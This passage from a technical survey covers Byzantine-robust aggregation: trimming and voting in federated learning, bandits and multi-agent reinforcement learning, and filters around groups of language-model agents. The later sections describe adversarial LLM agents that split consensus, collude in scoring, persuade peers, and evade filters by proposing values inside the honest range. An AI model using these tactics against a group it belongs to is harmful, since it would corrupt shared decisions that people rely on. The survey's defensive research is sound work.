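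The tests used three data sets with at least 1,000 clients, and included both earlier attacks and stronger new ones. At realistic shares of compromised clients, no attack reduced accuracy under the trimmed mean by more than about one percentage point. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1 per cent of clients compromised, the attack had no effect on the trimmed mean. A simpler defence that only limits the length of each update did about as well, and on one data set it did better than trimming when 10 per cent of clients were compromised.

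The evidence for plain averaging is less clear. For FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, the paper's introduction gives a loss of 10 points when 0.01 per cent of clients send arbitrary updates, but its results section gives about 2. Also, in the paper's description of the trimmed mean, the server discards as many values from each end as there are compromised clients, a number a real server would not know.

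The dispute depends largely on whether an attacker can create fake clients. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* found that its attacks became effective once 10 to 15 per cent of workers were compromised, and argued that an attacker could reach that share by adding many fake devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator prevents this, and say that an operator who cannot should fix that before using federated learning. They also leave out backdoors, which need not reduce overall accuracy.

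Their figures for phones do not carry over to small groups of institutions, where one compromised member can be a large share of the total. For such groups they argue instead that contracts and professional security make a takeover unlikely. If one does happen, trimming may offer little protection. In Mitra and colleagues' four-client study of jet engines, a backdoor succeeded 94.9 per cent of the time under plain averaging and 49.8 per cent under the trimmed mean. Krum reduced the backdoor's success to 6.4 per cent, but its results against attacks on overall accuracy varied widely from run to run.

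## Trimming and voting in multi-agent bandits and reinforcement learning

When agents that learn by trial and error share their results, one agent's false reports can mislead the others. The simplest trial-and-error problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. In each round, an agent chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward whose average it does not know. It must try every arm often enough to find the best one without choosing the others too often.

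Regret measures the reward an agent loses in those other rounds. Over T rounds, it is the expected total reward from always choosing the best arm minus the agent's own expected total reward. If the best arm has an average reward of 0.5 and an agent always chooses one with an average of 0.45, its regret after 10,000 rounds is 500.

UCB1, a standard rule for a single agent, keeps regret over T rounds to the order of log T. In round t, it chooses the arm with the highest sum of average reward so far and a bonus of √(2 log t / n), where n is the number of times the agent has tried that arm. The bonus is larger for arms the agent has rarely tried, so the agent returns to them.

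### A two-stage filter for bandits

Zhu, Koppel and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits*, let agents on a network pool their data. All agents face the same arms with the same average rewards, and at most f of each agent's in-neighbours are Byzantine. In every round, each agent reports how often it has tried each arm and its average reward from that arm. The receiver handles each arm separately:

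1. It drops every in-neighbour whose count, multiplied by κ, is below its own count. The constant κ is at least 1 and less than 2.
2. If more than 2f in-neighbours remain, it discards the f highest and f lowest averages and takes the mean of the rest and its own average.
3. If 2f or fewer remain, it uses only its own average.

Suppose f = 1, κ = 1.25, and an agent has an average of 0.52 from 100 trials. Honest in-neighbours report 0.50 from 120 trials, 0.55 from 90, 0.47 from 85 and 0.70 from 40. A Byzantine in-neighbour claims 0.10 from 500. The agent drops the report based on 40 trials, trims the lowest and highest remaining values, 0.10 and 0.55, and averages 0.47, 0.50 and 0.52 to get 0.50.

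A Byzantine agent can pass the first stage by claiming a large count. The first stage removes honest reports based on too little data, so the honest reports that reach the second stage are reliable. By the pairing argument, any false average that survives trimming lies between two honest averages, each based on nearly as many trials as the receiving agent's own, or more.

The pooled estimate is therefore more reliable than the agent's own, and the agent can explore less. It multiplies the squared bonus by

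g = κ/4 + κ/(4(m + 1)) + 1/(m + 1)²,

where m is the number of reports left after trimming. In the example m = 2 and g = 0.53, so the bonus is 27 per cent smaller than under UCB1. If the agent falls back on its own data, g = 1.

For an arm whose average reward is Δ below the best, the main term of the regret bound is 8g log T/Δ, where g takes its largest value over time. UCB1's bound has the same form with g = 1. Since g never exceeds 1, no honest agent's regret can exceed UCB1's bound on any network.

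The honest agents' total regret is strictly below the sum of their UCB1 bounds if every agent has at least 3f + 1 in-neighbours. With that many in-neighbours, the honest agent that has tried a given arm least often has at least 2f + 1 honest in-neighbours. All of them have tried the arm at least as often, so their reports pass the first stage. More than 2f reports remain, and the agent benefits from the pooled data.

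The benefit is limited because g never falls below κ/4, so even with very many neighbours, the main term of the bound is at least a quarter of its size under UCB1. These theorems also compare the filter with a bound on UCB1's regret, and UCB1 may do better than its bound. In tests with five agents, one of them Byzantine, every honest agent had lower regret with the filter than under UCB1 alone. With ten agents, two of them Byzantine, and links that changed at random, the filter sometimes did worse than UCB1.

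### Why the bias fades in bandits

In distributed training, small errors from false reports can add up from round to round. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by having agents report the averages of their own observations, not the filtered estimates, so a biased estimate in one round does not affect the next. As honest agents collect more data on an arm, their averages approach its true value, and the range of false reports that can pass the filter shrinks toward zero.

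*Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (Hu, Wang and Chen, 2026) extends the approach so that regret keeps falling as neighbourhoods grow. Its algorithm, DeMABAR, divides time into epochs of increasing length. Agents plan how often to try each arm during an epoch, favouring arms that did well in the previous one, and exchange results only when it ends. The filter again drops in-neighbours with too few trials and trims the rest, using a known upper limit α < ½ on the Byzantine share of each neighbourhood.

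Leaving out constants, the main term of their regret bound for each arm is

ln²T / ((1 − 2α)vΔ),

where v is the smallest neighbourhood size among the agent and its neighbours. The bound is inversely proportional to v but contains an extra factor of ln T. With T = 10,000 and α = ¼, v must exceed about 18 before this term is smaller than ln T/Δ, and the constants left out here raise that number. The known lower limit for any algorithm has only one factor of ln T, so there may be room for improvement. DeMABAR also needs much less communication. Ten agents that play 50,000 rounds each send results at most 13 times, whereas the 2023 method sends them every round.

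In Hu and colleagues' tests with two Byzantine agents, DeMABAR had lower regret than the 2023 filter, but a method in which agents ignore one another did about as well as DeMABAR. Hu and colleagues suggest their network may have been too small to show the advantage of cooperation.

### When agents have different rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions also affect the situations it faces later. The agent observes the current state, acts, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γ^k for some γ below 1.

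In the networked version, all agents observe the state and everyone's actions, but each sees only its own reward. The team wants to maximise the average reward, so each agent adjusts its value estimates using its own reward and then averages them with its in-neighbours' estimates. As with any plain average, one bad report can skew the result. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier result that one self-interested agent can lead all the others to policies that serve only its own objective.

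The agents' rewards differ here, so more data does not bring honest agents' estimates together as it does in bandits. *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (Hairi, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proves that no algorithm can guarantee the correct values when rewards differ, even for a fixed policy and a network in which every agent is directly linked to every other.

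The argument resembles Wu and Shi's example with three workers. Suppose ten agents always receive rewards of 1 through 10, respectively, and one of them is Byzantine but follows the protocol. The honest average is 6 if that agent has reward 1, and 5 if it has reward 10. With γ = 0.9, the correct values are 60 and 50, but the agents with rewards 2 through 9 receive the same messages in both cases, so they must reach the same answer.

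A weaker goal is a weighted average of the honest agents' rewards, with weights chosen by the algorithm. Hairi and colleagues show that even for this goal, no algorithm can guarantee a positive weight for more than h − f of the h honest agents. For example, suppose there are ten agents, f = 2, and the rewards are 1, 2, six 3s, 9 and 10. The answer can be at most 3 if the agents with rewards 9 and 10 are Byzantine, and must be at least 3 if those with rewards 1 and 2 are. The six agents with reward 3 cannot tell these cases apart, so the answer must be exactly 3. In the first case, the honest agents with rewards 1 and 2 must then have zero weight, so at most six of the eight honest agents have positive weight. Trimming the two lowest and two highest rewards also gives 3, so it does as well as any algorithm can on this example.

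Hairi and colleagues also propose a trimmed-mean algorithm for evaluating a policy. They prove that the honest agents come to agree when estimates have a single parameter, but their shared value may keep changing indefinitely. In a ten-agent navigation task with two Byzantine agents, the algorithm's error under the strongest attack was comparable to that of plain averaging without an attack.

### How far trimming ends up from the solution

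Wu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, estimate how large the remaining error can be. Each of their agents moves its estimate for the current state towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. It combines this step with a trimmed mean of its in-neighbours' parameters, coordinate by coordinate. After long training, the bound on the squared distance from the correct parameters is proportional to Dδ², where δ² limits how much honest agents' rewards differ and

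D = (number of honest agents) / (fewest values that any honest agent averages) − 1.

If all rewards are equal, δ² is 0 and the error disappears. Otherwise the error depends heavily on the network. With 100 honest agents and two Byzantine ones, suppose each honest agent trims two values from each end. If all agents are directly linked to each other, each honest agent averages 98 values and D is 0.02. If each honest agent has only ten in-neighbours, it averages seven values and D is 13.3.

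Trimming misses the exact solution both because false values can lie within the honest range and because information flows unevenly. As in training without a server, uneven flow gives some honest agents more influence than others, even if nobody sends a false value. Suppose two agents hold 0 and 1. If each averages both values, both move to 0.5 and their average stays at 0.5. If the second agent instead trims the first's value, they end at 0.5 and 1, and their average rises to 0.75.

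Figura and colleagues tried to limit the damage from false values within the honest range. When agents trim each parameter separately, a Byzantine agent can shift many parameters slightly, which can add up to a large error in the estimated value. In their method, the receiver uses each neighbour's parameters to compute one number, the neighbour's apparent prediction error in the current state, and trims those numbers instead. A Byzantine agent then influences only one number per update, whatever vector it sends. The method guarantees only that the policy ends up near a locally optimal one, and the proof requires the Byzantine agents' own policies to eventually converge.

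### Voting on copies of each message

Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace trimming with a vote and recover the solution the agents would reach without an attack. They can do this because they assume a weaker attacker. All agents are honest, but the attacker can alter or drop up to F transmissions across the whole network at each time step.

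The FRAC-MARL method uses two rounds of communication per time step. Each agent first sends its parameters to its neighbours, then forwards everything it received. Agent i may therefore receive several copies of agent k's message, one directly if they are linked and one through each neighbour they share. It accepts the most frequent version if it occurs at least r − F times, where r is a chosen number greater than 2F. It then averages the accepted parameters with its own. Exact matching works on these parameters for the same reason as in the two-hop votes used for average consensus.

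Agent i cannot accept a corrupted version. It counts at most one copy from each neighbour. If the copy from neighbour j is false, the attacker must have altered either a transmission to j in the first round or the transmission from j to i in the second. A false direct copy also requires an altered transmission. Each altered transmission can therefore account for at most one false copy at i, so i holds at most F false copies. Acceptance requires r − F copies, which is more than F because r > 2F.

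The true version passes if at least r routes connect the two agents, counting the direct link and each shared neighbour as one route. The attacker can spoil at most F of these routes, which leaves at least r − F true copies. For example, with F = 1 and r = 3, two matching copies out of three are enough.

### The network condition

The vote must also work in both directions, or it would cause the same uneven flow of information as trimming. Suppose F = 1 and r = 5, so acceptance takes four copies. If two agents have four routes between them, the attacker can spoil one copy in one direction and leave the other direction intact. If they have three routes, the attacker can forge a fourth copy of the true message in one direction. Pairs with two routes or fewer are safe because a forged copy brings the total to three at most.

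Lee and Panagou therefore define a network as (r, r′)-redundant if it meets two conditions:

- linking every pair of agents that has at least r routes produces a connected network;
- every other pair has at most r′ routes.

With r′ = r − 2F − 1, the attacker cannot affect which pairs accept each other's messages. The agents then behave exactly as if there were no attack and they were averaging over the network of pairs with at least r routes between them. If the value and reward estimates are linear in their parameters, those parameters converge with probability 1 to the same limits as without an attack. The policies converge to a locally stable solution of the attack-free learning process, which may not be the best possible policy.

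Checking this condition takes on the order of n³ steps for n agents, whereas checking the robustness that trimming needs is coNP-complete. If A is the matrix with a 1 for every linked pair and 0 elsewhere, the entries of A² + A count the routes of one or two links between each pair. A standard graph search then shows whether the pairs with at least r routes form a connected network.

The core network described earlier for trimming also meets this condition if it has r core nodes, or hubs. Two non-hub agents then share all r hubs, and a hub and a non-hub agent have a direct link and share the other r − 1 hubs. With r = 2F + 1 and ten agents, this network needs 24 of the 45 possible links for F = 1 and 35 for F = 2.

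### Voting and trimming on the same task

Lee and Panagou compared the methods on a simulated task in which ten agents had to form a circle around a landmark. Each agent's reward depended on its distance from an assigned place on the circle. The attacker added a moderate positive offset to the parameters sent over one or two of agent 1's links. The agents trained for 10,000 episodes of 35 steps, with five random seeds, on hub networks whose members changed places every 20 episodes. These networks also met the robustness condition for trimming.

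For both F = 1 and F = 2, voting reached the same reward level as training without an attack. The trimmed mean, the projection method from the work of Figura and colleagues, and plain averaging all levelled off at visibly lower rewards. The agents used small neural networks, which the convergence proof does not cover.

In an earlier experiment in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026), ten robots had to learn which pair to send on each of six tasks at the lowest cost, while an attacker corrupted one link per communication round. Voting led to the same pair as attack-free learning on all six tasks, but trimming led to a different pair on four of them.

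The false value in that test was always 10,000, and the costs were too low for any honest estimate to exceed 500. Trimming should therefore have removed every false value, and the errors probably arose because it also removed honest ones. Only the robots on a task incur its cost, so their estimates tend to be the highest, and trimming discards the highest first. The ten hospitals had the same problem when only two of them used the drug.

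The vote in this version is stricter because the attacker can corrupt F links in each round, and each attacked link can corrupt messages in both directions. Up to 2F agents may therefore relay a false copy, and the attacker can forge another F copies in the second round. A receiver needs 3F + 1 matching copies, and the proof requires 6F + 1 routes. For ten agents and F = 1, the hub network has seven hubs and 42 of the 45 possible links.

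### The price of exact recovery

Both versions fail if an agent itself lies, because an agent that sends the same false parameters to all its neighbours produces matching copies, which the vote accepts. Trimming at least keeps the values accepted from such an agent within the range of the honest ones. The exact result therefore doesn't contradict Hairi and colleagues' proof, in which the agent itself is Byzantine and its messages arrive unaltered.

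The limit on corrupted transmissions is also strict. With 24 links used in both directions and in both rounds, FRAC-MARL makes 96 transmissions per time step, and for F = 1 the guarantee covers only one corrupted transmission among them. If two agents are connected only through three shared hubs, an attacker can make the receiver accept a false message by altering two of the final transmissions to it in the same way, since two matching copies are enough for acceptance.

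Relaying also increases traffic. In the same network, agents send 48 parameter vectors per time step with trimming and 354 with the vote, because voting requires each agent to forward all the vectors it received to all its neighbours. If the attacker can only interfere with messages in transit, digital signatures would expose altered messages without a vote, but agents would still need other routes to replace dropped messages.

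## Filters around groups of language-model agents

An agent built on a language model receives its neighbours' messages in its prompt and replies with a number or text. It usually has no fixed update rule, only an instruction to help the group agree. A filter around such an agent is ordinary code that deletes some messages and passes the rest to the model.

### Agreement without a filter

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested how well such groups do on their own. Every honest agent starts with a random integer from 0 to 50 and has no reason to prefer it. In each round, the agents send one another a proposal and a short justification, then vote on whether to stop. A run ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeds only if all honest agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with it. This condition is stricter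 than requiring the number to be in the honest range.

Without any Byzantine agents, only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs succeeded. A simple program could succeed every time by having each agent adopt the smallest proposal from the first round. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4 per cent of runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8 per cent. Groups of four succeeded more often than groups of 16 (46.6 against 33.3 per cent). Qwen3-14B succeeded in 75.4 per cent of runs when the prompt did not mention that Byzantine agents might exist, and in 59.1 per cent when it did.

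Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B. The Byzantine agents had to send the same message to everyone, so they were malicious in LeBlanc and colleagues' sense. The success rate collapsed with just one of them. In most failed runs, time ran out before the honest agents agreed. They rarely settled on an invalid number.

### Trimming proposals before the model reads them

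In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) put a trimming filter around the agents in a similar game. Their 15 honest agents run Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, and must agree on an integer from 0 to 50. Each agent sees only the proposals from the previous round. Anand and Pappas prompt honest agents to move towards the bulk of the other proposals, and Byzantine agents to push either high or low to split the group. A trial succeeds if all honest agents hold the same integer at the end, even if it lies outside the honest range.

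With 15 honest agents, n ≥ 3b + 1 holds for up to seven Byzantine agents, so an algorithm exists that guarantees agreement. The prompted agents often failed even with well below seven Byzantine agents. The filter sorts the proposals and removes the b largest and b smallest before they reach the model. With the filter, the agents agreed in about 100 per cent of trials. The table gives success rates over ten trials at different temperatures. Temperature controls the randomness of a model's output.

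| Temperature | b = 0, no filter | b = 2, no filter | b = 2, filter | b = 4, no filter | b = 4, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

With six Byzantine agents present, the unfiltered agents failed in every trial, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

The filter also kept working when n was below 3b + 1. Anand and Pappas explain that the bound only means that some adversary could prevent agreement, and the one they used was not such an adversary. A second reason is that their Byzantine agents broadcast one value to everyone. In a fully connected network, W-MSR can tolerate such agents as long as they are a minority, so 15 honest agents allow up to 14 Byzantine ones.

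The filter made little difference on a sparser network. Anand and Pappas checked by exhaustive enumeration that this network meets the partition condition for up to four Byzantine agents. Within that limit, the agents agreed in most trials even without a filter, which the researchers attribute to the network's density. That explanation is doubtful, because unfiltered agents often failed on the fully connected network, which is denser. Prompt length may matter more, since agents with fewer neighbours have fewer proposals to read. Smaller groups also did better in the experiments by Berdoz and colleagues.

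### A fault budget that is too high

Because the true number of Byzantine agents, b, is unknown in practice, Anand and Pappas also ran trials with f fixed at 6 and b set to 0, 2 or 4. The filtered agents agreed in all ten trials at each value of b, compared with 60, 30 and 20 per cent of trials, respectively, without the filter.

A fixed trimming rule would have reached agreement here too. Trimming with f = 6 needs a 7-robust network when every node is honest, and 15 fully connected nodes are 8-robust. More surprisingly, the filter helped even when every agent was honest. With 15 agents and f = 6, deleting twelve proposals leaves each model only two or three from the middle of the list. This removes most of the disagreement, so the model only has to pick a number close to the few it can see.

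Setting the budget below b is the more dangerous mistake, but the experiment did not test it. Even that mistake might have looked harmless against these adversaries, because some push values high and others push them low.

The experiments have other limits. Most of the figures come from ten trials, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72 per cent. Unfiltered agents at temperature 0.5 with b = 2 succeeded in 10 to 70 per cent of trials, depending on the batch and the number of rounds. All agents ran the same small model. The adversaries aimed for the ends of the scale and did not know about the filter, and Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an adversary proposing values inside the honest range could evade it. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) later tested W-MSR with three honest Qwen3.5-9B agents and one adversary. The filter raised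 the agreement rate under every attack tested, but only from 14 to 23 per cent under the strongest, compared with 46 per cent without an attack.

### Why the guarantee does not carry over

The proofs for trimming assume that a node averages the reports that survive and gives each value it uses a minimum weight. A prompted model may do neither. If the filter leaves 20, 22 and 24, the model can still answer 30, perhaps because it misreads the list or tends to produce round numbers. Its neighbours then receive 30 from an honest agent, so the honest range has widened without any attack. The model can also keep repeating its old value, and then the range never shrinks.

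Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how often models break the averaging rule. Eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters each gave the probability that a claim was true, saw another agent's probability, and gave a new one. Depending on the model, 22 to 68 per cent of the new values fell outside the interval between the two earlier ones. Some of this was drift that also occurred when the model saw no other opinion. The share of values that left the interval in the direction opposite to this drift was still 4 to 38 per cent.

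Dhayalkar also ran groups of twelve agents. The gap between the highest and lowest value grew in 6 to 26 per cent of rounds, but never under plain averaging on the same schedule. Changing the network moved a group's final belief in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. A robust network therefore does not make up for an unsuitable update rule in such agents. The agents used no filter, and they discussed factual claims, on which models have priors from training. The gap may grow less often when the subject is an arbitrary integer.

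Program code could restore half of the guarantee by replacing any answer outside the range spanned by the agent's own value and the surviving reports with the nearest value inside it. The agent would then stay in the honest range by the same argument as for W-MSR. To guarantee agreement, the code would also have to force the agent to move by a minimum amount, at which point it might as well compute the average itself without the model.

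### Stronger models

A more capable model may follow a sensible rule without being forced to. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) found that in groups of 50 agents choosing between equivalent options, some models always reached full agreement and others never did. Each model also had a group size beyond which agreement no longer emerged.

*Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) compares six open models with GPT-5.6-sol on a harder task. In each game, 36 agents must all choose red or all choose blue within 50 rounds. Half earn slightly more if the group settles on red, the other half if it settles on blue, and nobody earns anything without unanimity. Each agent sees only its neighbours' colours. GPT-5.6-sol reached agreement in 129 of 180 games. In the six conditions that both played, the open models agreed in 2 of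 1,080 games. Across all their conditions, the open models agreed in 165 of 2,160 games, mostly when agents could message the whole group, an option GPT-5.6-sol never had.

GPT-5.6-sol did better largely because its agents followed the majority of their neighbours more closely and stuck less to their preferred colour. As a result, the layout of the network again affected the outcome. In a network of nine tight clusters of four, with a single link from each cluster to the next, its agents never reached agreement without messages and reached it in 18 of 30 games with messages. An agent that follows its neighbours' majority stays with its own cluster, much as trimming nodes do in the two groups of four. These games show that a stronger model can come closer to following a fixed rule, but not how it behaves under attack, because none of them included a Byzantine agent or a filter.

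### Scoring answers instead of sorting them

Groups of language models mostly have to agree on written answers. These can't be sorted by value, and two correct answers may have no sentence in common, so neither trimming nor exact matching applies directly. One workaround is to filter the scores that other models give the answers.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes a system called DecentLLMs, in which worker agents answer a question independently. Evaluator agents score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as factual errors and faulty logic, and exchange their scores by reliable broadcast. The system takes the geometric median of the evaluators' score vectors for each answer and selects the answer with the highest combined score.

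Jo and Park compare scoring with systems in which a leader proposes its own answer and the others vote on whether to accept it. An agent whose own answer is worse has reason to vote yes, so a mediocre proposal can reach the quorum. On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, scoring selected the correct answer 71 times, compared with 64 for a two-thirds quorum and 50 for a simple majority.

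Jo and Park assumed the results of the two baseline votes instead of having agents vote. They assumed that a two-thirds quorum would accept the answer about a third of the way down the ranking, and a majority quorum the one in the middle. With nine workers, those are the fourth- and fifth-ranked answers. The figures therefore show that the evaluators' top choice was right more often than their fourth or fifth. The comparison did not include an ordinary vote, in which each worker votes for the option it chose, so it does not show whether scoring beats one.

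The evaluators can be Byzantine too. Jo and Park tested this on one question by adding colluding evaluators to eight honest ones. The colluders gave a Byzantine worker's answer full marks and every other answer zero. An honest worker's correct answer won with up to six colluders, but the Byzantine answer won with seven, even though eight of the 15 evaluators were honest.

Trimming would have tolerated more Byzantine evaluators on this question. In the published totals, which are out of 100, no honest evaluator gave the false answer more than 39 or either of the two leading correct answers less than 66. Discarding the seven highest and seven lowest totals for each answer would have left 39 for the false answer and 66 for each of those two. But the honest scores were far from perfect. Even with only one Byzantine evaluator, one honest worker's wrong answer ranked above two correct ones.

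### Dropping the lowest-scored neighbours

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, adapt W-MSR to written answers on a network without separate evaluators. They call the method Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC). After giving a first answer, each agent repeats these steps:

1. It sends its answer to its neighbours.
2. It uses its own model to score its own answer and each neighbour's from 0 to 1.
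3. Among the neighbours that score lower than itself, it drops the f with the lowest scores, or all of them if there are fewer than f.
4. It prompts its model with the remaining answers and their scores, and the model may revise its answer or keep it.

Unlike W-MSR, the method trims only the low end, because a high score is not suspicious in itself. Each agent therefore drops at most f neighbours. An (f+1)-robust network then stays at least 1-robust, which means some agent can still reach all the others.

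This condition keeps information flowing but does not ensure that the information is correct, because it counts links from Byzantine agents as well as honest ones. In a fully connected group of seven with f = 3, an honest agent that misjudges the answers could drop its three honest neighbours and keep the three Byzantine ones. Lee and colleagues identify overconfident agents as a key weakness, because such agents give correct answers low scores and discard them.

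In most of the experiments, four of seven agents ran a strong model, two ran a weak one, and one was adversarial. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, agents in a fully connected network exchanged answers for six rounds. The weak agents' accuracy rose from 42 to 55 per cent and the strong agents' from 68 to 72. Under an earlier method in which agents report their own confidence, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 68 to 47 per cent, because the adversary always claimed a confidence of 1.

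A test with GPT-5.6-sol used four honest agents and three adversaries on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. The honest agents solved every problem before communicating. After six rounds of communication, their accuracy was 93 per cent with SAC and 10 per cent with self-reported confidence. A plain majority vote on the first answers would have done better than SAC, since four correct answers outvote three false ones. Exchanging answers is useful when some agents need help, as the weak ones did on MATH-500.

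The adversaries in all these tests repeated a weak model's answers to unrelated questions, which are easy to score low. Plausible wrong answers would test the scoring harder. The networks were also small, with only seven or nine agents.

### When honest models make the same mistake

Lee and colleagues count the weak agents as Byzantine even though they follow the protocol, because a wrong answer does the same harm whatever its cause. Their f of 3 therefore covers one adversary and two weak agents. This works only if the number of agents that are wrong at once is limited, but language models tend to get the same questions wrong.

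Suppose nine agents vote among several options, with f = 2 and two Byzantine agents. Four of the seven honest agents choose the correct option. If the other three each make a different mistake, the Byzantine agents can raise one wrong option to only three votes, and the correct option wins with four. If the three make the same mistake, the Byzantine agents can raise that option to five votes, and it wins. The number of Byzantine agents is within the limit f in both cases, but the correct option is sure to win only if its lead among honest votes exceeds f. That lead is three votes in the first case and one in the second.

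Shared mistakes can defeat a vote without any Byzantine agent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, although fewer than one such case would be expected if they erred independently. On 29 of the 51, all nine chose the same wrong label, so even a rule requiring a unanimous vote would have accepted it. Some of the labels treated as correct are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagree.

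The majority of the nine was right 72.0 per cent of the time. In a simulation in which the models had the same individual error rates but erred independently, it was right about 94 per cent of the time. The best single model reached 71.8 per cent, so the other eight added almost nothing. To express this loss, Kohli uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated ones are worth:

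k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, the nine votes are worth about 2.2. However many similar models join, the number cannot exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best member of the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A filter that counts matching answers cannot distinguish these shared errors from agreement among honest agents.

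Voting protects against a single weak model. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) combined three models that individually failed on 0, 7 and 30 of one set of about 70 cases. Their majority vote failed on one case, which is far better than the weakest model but no better than the strongest. A designer would have to identify the strongest model in advance to use it alone.

How much shared error remains depends on the questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 17 models all failed on 5.2 per cent of MATH-500, so no rule for choosing among their answers could score above 94.8 per cent. But each of 130 graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models.

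Choosing models that differ from one another slightly reduces the number of wrong majority answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared diverse groups with equally capable ones on ten benchmarks and found fewer wrong majority answers from the diverse groups on all ten. The reduction was 0.9 per 100 questions on MMLU-Pro. It was largest, at 4.3 per 100, on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. On that test, the diverse groups also gave 1.2 fewer correct answers per 100 and left more questions unanswered.
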